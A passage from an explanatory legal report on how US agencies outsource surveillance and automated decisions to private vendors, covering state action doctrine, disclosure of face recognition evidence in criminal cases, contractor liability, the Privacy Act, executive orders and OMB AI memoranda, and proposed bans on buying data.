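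The limit on contracting out inherently governmental functions leaves vendors a lot of room. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these functions and normally excludes gathering information for officials, advising them or making recommendations to them. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office listed the direct conduct of criminal investigations as inherently governmental. A contractor therefore could not take over a federal investigation, but it could assemble the evidence, rank the suspects and recommend whom to question first, and an official who followed that recommendation would still formally have made the decision.

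The rule's future is also uncertain. Agencies have been using the rewritten text on an interim basis. In June 2026, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the council in charge of the regulation proposed to make the text permanent and to have any section not required by statute expire after four years unless the council renews it. The 1998 Act uses its definition mainly to make agencies list work that contractors could do, so parts of the ban on contracting out may rest on policy rather than statute and need renewal. In any case, the regulation covers only federal purchases, so it would not have stopped Michigan from automating its fraud findings.

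The Constitution has a similar limit, known as the private non-delegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the rest of the industry. Congress had given some private parties power over others, including competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how easily an agency can satisfy the doctrine. The Federal Communications Commission runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company produces the financial projections behind the fees that carriers pay. The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting the fees. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because the company was subordinate to the commission, which could change the projections and had the final say. Under the commission's rules,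 the projections could even take effect if the commission did nothing for 14 days.

A federal agency that buys risk scores could probably meet that standard by keeping the power to reject them. It would be more open to challenge if the vendor's model also chose the criteria and nobody at the agency could tell what they were. Even then, the agency might meet the standard, because *Consumers' Research* concerned legal authority and the Court did not require officials to redo the company's work.

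### Houston's secret teacher scores

Due process can apply to an agency that acts on a vendor's output without understanding it. The Houston school district rated teachers partly on scores from the software company SAS, which also worked on Michigan's fraud system. SAS used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress, and the district could use low scores as a reason to dismiss a teacher. SAS treated its formula as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the teachers or the district. Crawford and Schultz note that no district employee could explain how it worked.

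In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. Teachers facing dismissal have a right to contest the reasons, but these teachers could not check whether their scores were correct. The judge rejected their other constitutional claims. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

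Nobody had to prove that SAS was a state actor, because the school district had made the employment decisions. The judge also saw no need to take away the company's trade secret formula, though the district might have to stop basing dismissals on it. An agency therefore takes a legal risk when it relies on a score it can't explain, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong.

But procedural due process applies only when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The teachers had a protected interest in their jobs, and people already receiving benefits usually have one in their payments. Someone whom a vendor's model has only flagged for closer surveillance normally hasn't been deprived of any such interest, so the police could follow them for months because of an unexplained score without having to offer a hearing.

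### Treating AI vendors as state actors

Crawford and Schultz propose to close some of these gaps by treating certain AI vendors as state actors. They distinguish a vendor that supplies a tool, such as a word processor, from one whose system supplies the main reasoning behind a government decision. They compare the first to a company that sells scalpels to a prison hospital, and the second to the doctor who decides on the treatment. They think the case for liability is strongest when the agency can't explain or repair the system, no other law holds the vendor accountable, or trade secrecy hides the evidence.

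In a 2018 decision in the Michigan case, the judge dismissed the claimants' state-law claims against the vendors but let constitutional claims proceed, so without state action the vendors would have faced no claims at all. A vendor that is a party to a case must also disclose evidence, and a court can order it to fix its system.

Crawford and Schultz's use of the public function test is less convincing. They infer from *West* that a function's exclusivity depends on whether the person affected could get the service elsewhere. The *Halleck* majority asked instead who had performed the function historically. They also count the assessment of public employees as a public function, but private employers routinely assess their staff. *Rendell-Baker* concerned staff dismissals at a publicly funded school.

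The joint action test gives them firmer support, particularly after the 2022 ruling on FAST and CSG. But it works best against firms that put their staff inside an agency. If courts adopted the proposal on that basis, vendors could reduce their risk by selling a standard product and leaving the agency to run it alone, and the agency would then probably understand the system even less.

The line between a tool and a decision-maker is also hard to draw when an official approves every score. Crawford and Schultz accept that the argument is weaker for criminal risk scores, because the judge still decides the sentence. They also say in a footnote that their approach would not affect general-purpose software or AI. That exemption seems sensible for an email program, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that an agency has instructed to judge benefit claims, since the vendor built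 the model and the agency set its task.

For most people harmed by an automated decision, suing the agency, as in *Houston*, is simpler because the Constitution already binds the agency. Such a suit can stop an agency from using a score, but it may not compensate anyone. Michigan had sovereign immunity from claims for damages, and the supervisors won their appeal, so claimants who had lost tax refunds or gone bankrupt had good reason to pursue the vendors.

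## Secrecy, evidence and lawsuits when a vendor did the work

Suppose someone breaks a shop window during the protest described earlier. The city police send a picture of the culprit to a vendor, whose face recognition software picks out the wrong marcher. A witness then chooses that marcher from a photo lineup, and the police make an arrest. The marcher may have good legal arguments, since the city bans face recognition and a court might treat the vendor as an arm of the police. But the marcher can't use those arguments without knowing about the search, and even good ones may not lead to a remedy.

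### A lead that never reaches the file

The police can treat the vendor's result as a lead, show the photograph to a witness, and record only the witness's choice.

NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief from an association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a similar case in Cleveland. After a killing in February 2024, police sent footage from a convenience store to a state intelligence group, which ran a face from it through Clearview AI. The search returned photographs of several people. A detective then applied for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home and told the judge that police had "received an identification" from the group, without mentioning face recognition.

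A vendor's contract can give a detective a reason to leave the vendor out of a police report. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2024) reports that some face recognition companies make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements to protect their products from competitors. Such an agreement can't override a prosecutor's constitutional duty to disclose evidence, but if the report omits the vendor, the prosecutor may not know there is anything to disclose.

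### Records that stay with the vendor

The marcher could also request records under a freedom of information law. City police are covered by state laws, which vary widely, but two Supreme Court cases on the federal Act show how a vendor's involvement can hinder a request.

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that private researchers had done with federal grants. The Court held that the data were not agency records because the agency had never obtained them, even though it had a right to. An agency that subscribes to alerts may likewise hold only the alerts, while the vendor keeps the search logs, the rejected candidates and the error tests. In 2007 Congress extended the Freedom of Information Act to records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf for records management. That helps requesters if the vendor stores the agency's own files, but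 probably not if the vendor created the records for itself.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) concerned records that the agency did have. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and lower courts had applied this exemption only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that condition and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A vendor can meet the first part of this test by keeping its information private, and the agency can provide the assurance in the contract. Since 2016, an agency withholding records must also reasonably foresee some harm from disclosure, which requesters can dispute.

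Records requests can still work. In 2022, after several lawsuits, the NYPD had to release records showing it had used Clearview, New Jersey Monitor reported.

### What the federal inventories show

Federal agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires them to include systems that a third party developed or bought for them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems and most basic and applied research. An agency may keep an entry off the public list if freedom of information law would let it withhold the information, so a vendor's trade secrets can limit what appears here too. It may not withhold an entry to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

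The latest government-wide list, published on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 AI uses, about 69 per cent more than the corrected 2024 figure of 2,133 reported by FedScoop. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent because it uses an early 2024 count of 1,757. Some of the increase reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects.

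Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that most of the entries give no details of how the agency got the system. Among those that do, about 63 per cent involved contractors. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", which requires the agencies to take extra precautions, but more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks.

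A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. That wording makes vendor leads easy to exclude, because an agency can say that the principal basis was the witness, or the officer who checked the match. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings also identified nine Justice Department law enforcement uses that counted as risky in 2024 but not in 2025.

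Entries can also disappear. The FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The marcher would learn little from these lists anyway, because they don't cover city police and they describe types of use rather than individual searches.

### What the defence can demand

Once the police have charged the marcher, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the defendant, including evidence known to others who acted for the government in the case. The marcher therefore has to persuade the judge that the vendor acted for the government.

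The leading case on face recognition is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state police centre found no match for his face and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the NYPD, whose analyst named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him out of photo arrays, although one had not been there during the robbery.

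Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, any edits to the picture, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two and said the defence should subpoena the rest. The appeals court disagreed and treated the NYPD centre as part of the prosecution team, because the centre had run the search at New Jersey's request and produced the information that led to the charge. The defence needed the details to test the match, challenge the investigation and look for other suspects.

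A private vendor that runs a search for the police does much the same work as the NYPD's analyst. But the same court had held in *State v. Robertson* (2014) that the duty to disclose did not extend to a private contractor's repair records for a breath-testing machine, so the defendant had to subpoena the company. Prosecutors in cases involving a private vendor will cite *Robertson*, though *Arteaga* seems the closer comparison if the vendor picked out the suspect, because the contractor in *Robertson* only maintained a machine.

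Arteaga gained little from winning. After the ruling, prosecutors said they couldn't provide the material, largely because the search had taken place in another state. They had not told the appeals court that they would be unable to get it. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty and went home to his children. In 2024, Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to issue their own subpoenas.

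In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling but kept its core. Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a murder case. Police had run a suspect's Instagram photograph through a regional face recognition system, and one search ranked Miles eighth of ten possible matches. The state police later said they had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

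The court held that prosecutors must say which tool the police used, who made and operated it, and what is known about its errors. They must also disclose how the police used it, including the original picture, any edits and the other matches. The defence will normally be entitled to at least this much. If the prosecution shows good cause to protect source code or other trade secrets, the defendant has to show a "particularized need" for them. Miles's lawyer was not sure that the code would help.

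The court left it to the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors don't produce the information. This may be the most important question for vendors. A vendor's refusal won't hurt the prosecution if there is no penalty, but if the judge excludes the identification, police departments will have a strong reason to require disclosure in their vendor contracts.

### Getting the evidence excluded

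Proving that the police broke a rule may not keep the evidence out of court. Federal courts exclude evidence mainly when the police have violated the Constitution. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court admitted recordings that a tax agent made without the approval his agency's rules required. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), it refused to exclude drugs that police found after an arrest that state law did not allow, because the arrest satisfied the Fourth Amendment. So the city's ban on face recognition probably won't help the marcher at trial unless the ban or state law provides for exclusion. Even in *Arteaga*, the court rejected the argument that the employees' identifications should be barred because they came from untested technology.

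Constitutional violations also often go unremedied because of the good-faith exception. Resch gives the example of *United States v. Smith* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit said the Fourth Amendment categorically prohibits geofence warrants but still let prosecutors use the evidence. An agency that buys location data has no warrant to rely on, so it should find good faith harder to show. It could argue that its lawyers had considered the purchase legal and that there was no misconduct to deter. That argument would have been reasonable before *Chatrie* but is much weaker now.

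The omission in Tolbert's case is important because an officer who knowingly misleads the judge usually can't claim good faith. The police had found a handgun in his apartment. His lawyers compared the Clearview result to an anonymous tip, which is not enough on its own for a warrant, and the trial judge agreed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. In January 2025 the judge excluded everything found in the search. The Ohio Eighth District Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025) reversed that decision in September and sent the case back. ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) shows that the state was appealing again by April 2026, so the trial court had presumably ruled against it a second time.

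### Who has standing to sue

The marcher can at least point to an arrest. Other people at the protest may suspect that a vendor tracked them but be unable to prove it, and a federal court won't hear a claim from someone who can't show a concrete injury.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign intelligence surveillance because they often spoke to people abroad who were likely targets. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing, because they could not show that interception of their calls was "certainly impending" and could not create an injury by spending money to avoid it. The majority noted that the government would have to notify anyone against whom it used the intercepted material in court, so somebody might eventually be able to sue. People have less chance to sue over purchased data. Resch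 points out that agencies obtain it without notifying the people in it, and often without defence lawyers or courts knowing.

Standing can also limit claims against the vendor. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged 8,185 people in the class as possible matches. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false flags. A person falsely matched in a vendor's database may therefore have no claim until the vendor sends the match to the police.

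### Whom the marcher can sue

The answer depends on whether the agency was federal and whether a public employee or a contractor did the harm.

| Who did the harm | Damages for violating the Constitution | Ordinary injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| City or state officer | Available under section 1983, but qualified immunity often defeats it | State law often gives immunity |
| Vendor working for a city or state | Available if the vendor counts as a state actor; qualified immunity is uncertain | Generally available |
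| Federal officer | Rarely available | Usually only against the United States, with many exceptions |
| Vendor working for a federal agency | Unavailable against the company, and in most cases against its staff | Available unless the vendor lawfully did what the government authorised |

Section 1983 doesn't cover people who act under federal authority. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents over a warrantless search of his home, but it has since refused nearly every request to extend that decision. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), a prisoner with a heart condition had a heart attack after staff at a privately run halfway house made him take the stairs, and the Court would not allow a constitutional claim against the company. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), it also rejected one against the employees of a private federal prison, because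 the prisoner could sue them for negligence under state law.

That reasoning works better for an untreated injury than for surveillance. State privacy law generally protects people from highly offensive intrusions into private matters, and a camera in a public square may not qualify. A person watched by a federal contractor because of their politics could therefore have a serious constitutional complaint but no claim for damages.

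A vendor working for city police can be easier to sue than the officers, if a court treats it as a state actor, because officers have qualified immunity unless they violated clearly established law. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied that immunity to guards at a private prison in Tennessee, partly because competition already gave the company a reason to do the work properly. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), it granted the immunity to a private lawyer hired by a California city to help investigate a firefighter on sick leave. The lawyer worked closely with city officials on one inquiry, whereas the prison company ran a whole operation with little supervision. A large surveillance vendor looks more like the prison company, but FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* points out that the Court has never decided whether corporate contractors can claim the immunity.

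A guilty plea can prevent much of this. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), people generally can't win damages under section 1983 if winning would imply that a conviction still in force was invalid. A marcher who pleaded guilty to get out of jail might therefore lose the lawsuit.

### Claims that work only against contractors

Contractors have their own federal defence under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), which protects them when they do what the government validly authorised. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to extend this into a general immunity. The Navy had hired an advertising company to send recruiting texts to young people who had agreed to receive them. A subcontractor texted more than 100,000 people, including Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed. Gomez could sue the company under a federal law against unwanted calls and texts,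 although that law did not let him sue the Navy.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited the defence further in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (February 2026). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for ICE. Detainees alleged that GEO made them clean shared areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said it had followed ICE's instructions. The trial judge found that it had gone far beyond its contract, and GEO appealed immediately instead of going to trial.

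The Court held that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability and does not give a contractor immunity from being sued, so GEO could not appeal until the case was over. Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* that the majority also rejected the idea that a company can acquire the government's own immunity through a contract. The federal government had supported the detainees on this point. A surveillance vendor that is sued therefore can't use an early appeal on this defence to delay disclosing its documents.

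Two months later, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*, the Court allowed a soldier to sue a military contractor for an injury in a war zone. A Taliban operative who worked for Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in 2016, permanently disabling Army Specialist Winston Hencely. Hencely accused Fluor of negligently supervising the bomber. The Court held 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Thomas (2026), that federal law did not block the claim, since the military had neither required nor authorised the conduct at issue. Service members generally can't sue the government for such injuries, as *When You Are Injured on Active Duty Because of the Negligence of Someone* (Wright, 2026) explains, so the military's outsourcing put Hencely in a better position to sue.

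Privacy statutes can have the same effect. In March 2025, Clearview settled a group of lawsuits over its collection of biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Many of the claims relied on Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue private companies but doesn't apply to state or local government. The law also exempts contractors while working for a state agency or local government, so a vendor may escape liability for searches the police requested. Contract law offers the marcher less, because they have no agreement with the vendor and normally can't enforce the vendor's agreement with the police.

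Outsourcing is most likely to leave people better off when the vendor broke an ordinary law, the agency had not authorised the conduct, and the agency itself would have been immune. It tends to leave them worse off when the only wrong is a constitutional violation and the agency is federal. The more closely an agency directs a vendor, the easier it is to argue that the vendor is a state actor, but also the easier it is for a federal contractor to defend itself by saying it followed government instructions. That defence fails if the instructions were unlawful.

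The marcher's claim against the face recognition company would be difficult even if the company had no immunity. Vendors such as Clearview warn that their results are not admissible in court, and police often receive them only as leads. Tolbert's lawyers used Clearview's disclaimer to attack the warrant. In a negligence suit, the company could use the same disclaimer to blame the police for arresting someone based on a lead.

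## Rules written to reach vendors

Some US rules are written to apply when an agency hands its work to somebody else. A pass-through rule applies to whoever does the work, typically by covering anything done "by or on behalf of" an agency. Other rules forbid an agency to ask others to do what it may not do itself, forbid it to pay for certain data, or restrict the company that sells the data. Small differences in wording determine which purchases each rule covers.

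### Records kept for an agency

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with records about US citizens and permanent residents. A provision especially relevant to protests bars agencies from keeping, collecting or using a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The ban does not apply if a statute or the person authorises it, or if the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity.

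Section 552a(m) extends the Privacy Act to some contractors. It applies when a contract provides for a system of records to be run "by or on behalf of the agency" as part of the agency's work (reproduced in the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act*, 2020). The agency must then apply the Act's requirements to that system, and the contractor and its staff count as agency employees under the Act's criminal penalties.

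This wording covers a case database that a company runs for ICE, but not a data broker's own database, because a system of records has to be under an agency's control. The broker built its database for its own business and sells access to many customers, so the database remains under the broker's control even if ICE searches it every day. People can't use the Act to see or correct what the broker holds about them.

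The Act does apply to the agency's own files once the agency stores the broker's answers and looks them up by name. An agency that buys a whole dataset may therefore take on more duties than one that pays for searches and keeps a few results. The First Amendment provision goes further than most of the Act, since the D.C. Circuit held in *Albright v. United States* (1980) that it can apply to a record outside any system of records. It could cover an ICE note about one protester, although ICE would probably invoke the law enforcement exception. A list of protesters that a vendor kept for its own customers would still fall outside the provision.

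### Asking somebody else to do it

Executive Order 12333, issued by President Reagan as *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981) and amended three times since, governs the US intelligence agencies. Section 2.12 forbids them to "participate in or request any person to undertake activities forbidden by this Order". The rule covers any such request, whether or not there is a contract and regardless of who keeps the records. For example, the order generally bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the United States, so the CIA can't ask a private investigator to plant a microphone in an office in Chicago.

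The rule is weak because it covers only what the order itself forbids. The order lets agencies collect publicly available information about US persons under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Defense Department's 2016 manual of such procedures counts information as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase". If an agency may buy the data, the rule doesn't stop it from asking someone to sell it.

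A vendor that already offers a product also hasn't been asked to do anything new. President Carter's 1978 order, which Reagan's replaced, was broader on this point. In the American Presidency Project's copy, the section "Restrictions on Indirect Participation in Prohibited Activities" covers encouraging others, directly or indirectly, as well as asking them. A regular government customer might encourage a vendor's surveillance without ever requesting it.

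President Biden's Executive Order 14093, issued in March 2023, applies a similar idea to commercial spyware, software sold to break into phones or computers remotely without the owner's consent. An agency may not use a product operationally if it determines that doing so would pose significant counterintelligence or security risks to the US government, or that there is a significant risk that a foreign government or person will misuse the product. It also may not "request or directly enable a third party" to use such a product. The word "enable" makes this ban wider than section 2.12. It could cover an agency that pays for a contractor's licence and supplies a target's phone number, even if no official asks for a particular hack.

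The ban still depends on the agency's own assessment of the product. An agency head can also waive it for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

ICE's dealings with Paragon Solutions, the Israeli-founded maker of the Graphite spyware, show how much leeway this leaves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*, ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's US branch on 27 September 2024, and the government suspended it on 8 October after a White House review. That December, news outlets reported that a Florida investment firm had bought Paragon for $500 million and planned to merge it with REDLattice, a US company. By September 2025, ICE was lifting the suspension.

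Cooper Quintin of the EFF argued that the sale let ICE circumvent the order, which Quintin described as a ban on spyware under foreign control. But a change of owner alone shouldn't have satisfied the order, which also directs agencies to consider whether foreign governments have used a product against journalists or activists. Quintin cited findings that Paragon's spyware had been used against both in Italy. ICE could reply that the order lets it consider whether the vendor has since dealt with the problem, such as by cancelling contracts.

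ICE later told members of Congress that it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Political Bytes' *DHS says ICE has no relationship with spyware maker Paragon* (2026) reported that Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, certified that this use complied with the order. The contract closed on 20 January 2026, according to a procurement notice cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign made spyware*. In May DHS said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner.

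The order still seems to have been in force then. However, Michigan Public reported that the Trump administration had lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator, another spyware tool.

### AI used on an agency's behalf

The main federal rules on agencies' AI are two OMB memoranda of 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. The two replaced Biden-era memoranda but kept much of the earlier structure, including a chief AI officer at each agency (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*).

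M-25-21 applies to AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" agencies. The Privacy Act uses similar wording about sets of records, but M-25-21 uses it about the AI itself, so the agency doesn't need to control a database. If ICE hires a company to look for threats and the company runs a model on its own servers, the company is using AI on ICE's behalf.

The answer is less clear if the vendor sells the same alerts to 50 customers. An agency could argue that the vendor uses AI for its own product and that the agency buys only information. OMB didn't define "on behalf of", but M-25-22 covers AI services as well as AI systems, which suggests OMB meant to include at least some purchases of a model's output.

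The strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that many police uses meet this test, including:

- identifying criminal suspects or matching faces;
- monitoring social media;
- tracking people's physical location.

The presumption applies if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does, and an official can rebut it in writing. The word "a" matters because a decision can have more than one principal basis. A footnote in M-25-22 confuses this by paraphrasing the test as "the primary basis", though it refers to M-25-21 for the meaning. M-25-21 also says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision, so an agency can't rule out the category merely by having an officer check each alert.

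Agencies still have some freedom to read the category narrowly. In August 2026 the federal government's personnel office said that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. A vendor's trade secrets don't excuse the agency from testing. If the agency can't see the code or data, it must find another method, such as querying the service and studying the answers.

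Since April 2026 agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small pilots can be exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year, and the agency must generally publish a summary.

M-25-22 requires agencies to include contract terms that ensure compliance with the high-impact rules and let agencies test the product regularly, using data the vendor can't see. Agencies must also prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. The memorandum applies to contracts advertised from 30 September 2025, and to older ones when an agency uses an option to extend them.

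### AI the agency didn't ask for

M-25-22 exempts AI "used incidentally by a contractor", which includes AI that the contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't require it. If ICE orders a weekly report on threats to its buildings and doesn't say how to produce it, the vendor can use face recognition or a language model without bringing the purchase under the memorandum. So an agency may avoid the rules by specifying what it wants to know and leaving the method to the vendor.

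OMB tells agencies to consider the risks of AI that vendors use without being asked and to decide whether a solicitation should require disclosure, but it doesn't make disclosure compulsory. M-25-21 has no equivalent exception, so it might still apply to the vendor's AI, but an agency can't test a model it doesn't know about.

In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens (Wilkinson 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Asked about the rules, an ICE spokesperson said that "to the extent" the company used AI, ICE would assess its role against DHS's AI directive. The answer leaves it unclear whether ICE knew what AI the company would use at the time it awarded the contract.

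The directive took effect that month. It prohibits improper use of AI for "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", which appears relevant to a contract covering a million people. But it also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that one. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the high-impact requirements. But the ban on mass monitoring is DHS's own, and the OMB memoranda contain no equivalent that would apply if DHS waived it.

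### What the OMB memoranda leave out

Both memoranda exclude AI that is part of a national security system. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from all of M-25-22 and from M-25-21's high-impact rules. These agencies have their own policies, but a June 2026 presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

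The exclusion for common commercial products is narrower than it sounds. OMB tells agencies to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, but a general-purpose chatbot normally isn't, even if it is widely used, because AI is its main purpose. A face search tool built for the police normally isn't exempt either.

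M-25-21's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS system was a state project, so these federal rules would not have covered it. But a federal system that used fixed rules to detect fraud could also fall outside them, even though it could make the same mistakes as MiDAS.

Even where the memoranda apply, people can't easily enforce them. M-25-21 says in a footnote that it creates no rights for the public. Someone misidentified by an untested model could complain to the agency, but could sue only under another law.

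OMB does not appear to have amended either memorandum, since no title on its list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 suggests a change to them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memorandum, added contract requirements for language models, but these concern bias in a model's answers and expire after two years unless OMB extends them. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has separate AI contract terms that took effect on 19 October 2026.

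### Bans on buying

A legislature can avoid most arguments about whom a vendor works for by regulating the payment. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed by 219 to 199 in April 2024, would have barred police and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain records from third parties "in exchange for anything of value". It covered records from people's phones and online accounts, including app location data that section 2702 does not cover. Another provision, aimed at firms such as Clearview, covered data that a company had obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms. The Senate never voted on the bill.

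The bill would have left two gaps. It would not have covered data an agency got free, because the agency would not have paid anything of value for it. Outsiders sometimes fund surveillance, as a philanthropy did for Baltimore's planes. The bill also probably would not have covered a company's footage from its own street cameras, because that footage comes from neither a phone nor an online account.

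Supporters then tried to attach a purchase ban to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the intelligence agencies wanted renewed. Section 702 lets agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. These include messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would have required a warrant for those searches and restricted purchases from data brokers.

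The strategy had produced no ban by early December 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how lawmakers who wanted a warrant rule held out for changes in April and accepted only a ten-day extension. On 5 June, Republicans seeking changes helped block a renewal in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Section 702 lapsed a week later.

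The lapse gave the reformers less leverage than they might have hoped, because a court had approved a year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that collection could continue until 17 March 2027. The lapse also didn't limit purchases, since agencies don't need section 702 to buy data. In November, supporters of renewal tried to add it to the annual defence bill. The EFF and more than 25 other groups objected and again asked Congress to restrict purchases from brokers. The new Congress may be more receptive, since its Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

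Montana has gone further than Congress. Its 2025 law, the first of its kind in any state, bars state and local government from buying several kinds of personal data, including precise location and biometric data. Police can still get the data through legal process, either with a warrant or with an investigative subpoena, which is easier to obtain. The law doesn't bind federal agencies working in Montana.

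### What a ban might cost investigators

Opponents of purchase bans argue that the bans would deprive police of leads. Early in an investigation, police may have no suspect and sometimes too little evidence for a warrant. A cheap search of phone locations can narrow the possibilities within hours. This argument is stronger now that Google no longer answers geofence warrants for Location History.

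The police don't need a suspect's name to get a warrant, and in *Chatrie* they got one without it. They need probable cause, which means good reason to think that the records will contain evidence of a crime, and they could serve the warrant on a broker. A ban with an exception for warrants would mostly slow them down, though it would also block searches in cases where they couldn't show probable cause. An emergency exception could cover most searches for missing people.

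The Biden administration also opposed the 2024 bill because, it argued, Americans would gain no privacy if foreign governments and private companies could still buy the data. This argument was always incomplete, since private companies don't have the government's power to arrest people. It is weaker now because Congress that same month barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other designated adversaries.

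There is little public evidence of how much harm a ban would do. Defenders of section 702 can cite a government figure, quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it. They have offered no comparable figure for purchased data, and one police department dropped Fog because it didn't help investigations. The FBI's searches for Americans in section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The bureau can therefore operate with far fewer searches, but these figures don't measure what it missed. Opponents are probably right that investigators would lose some cases under a ban, but they haven't shown that the number would be large.

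### Restrictions on the seller

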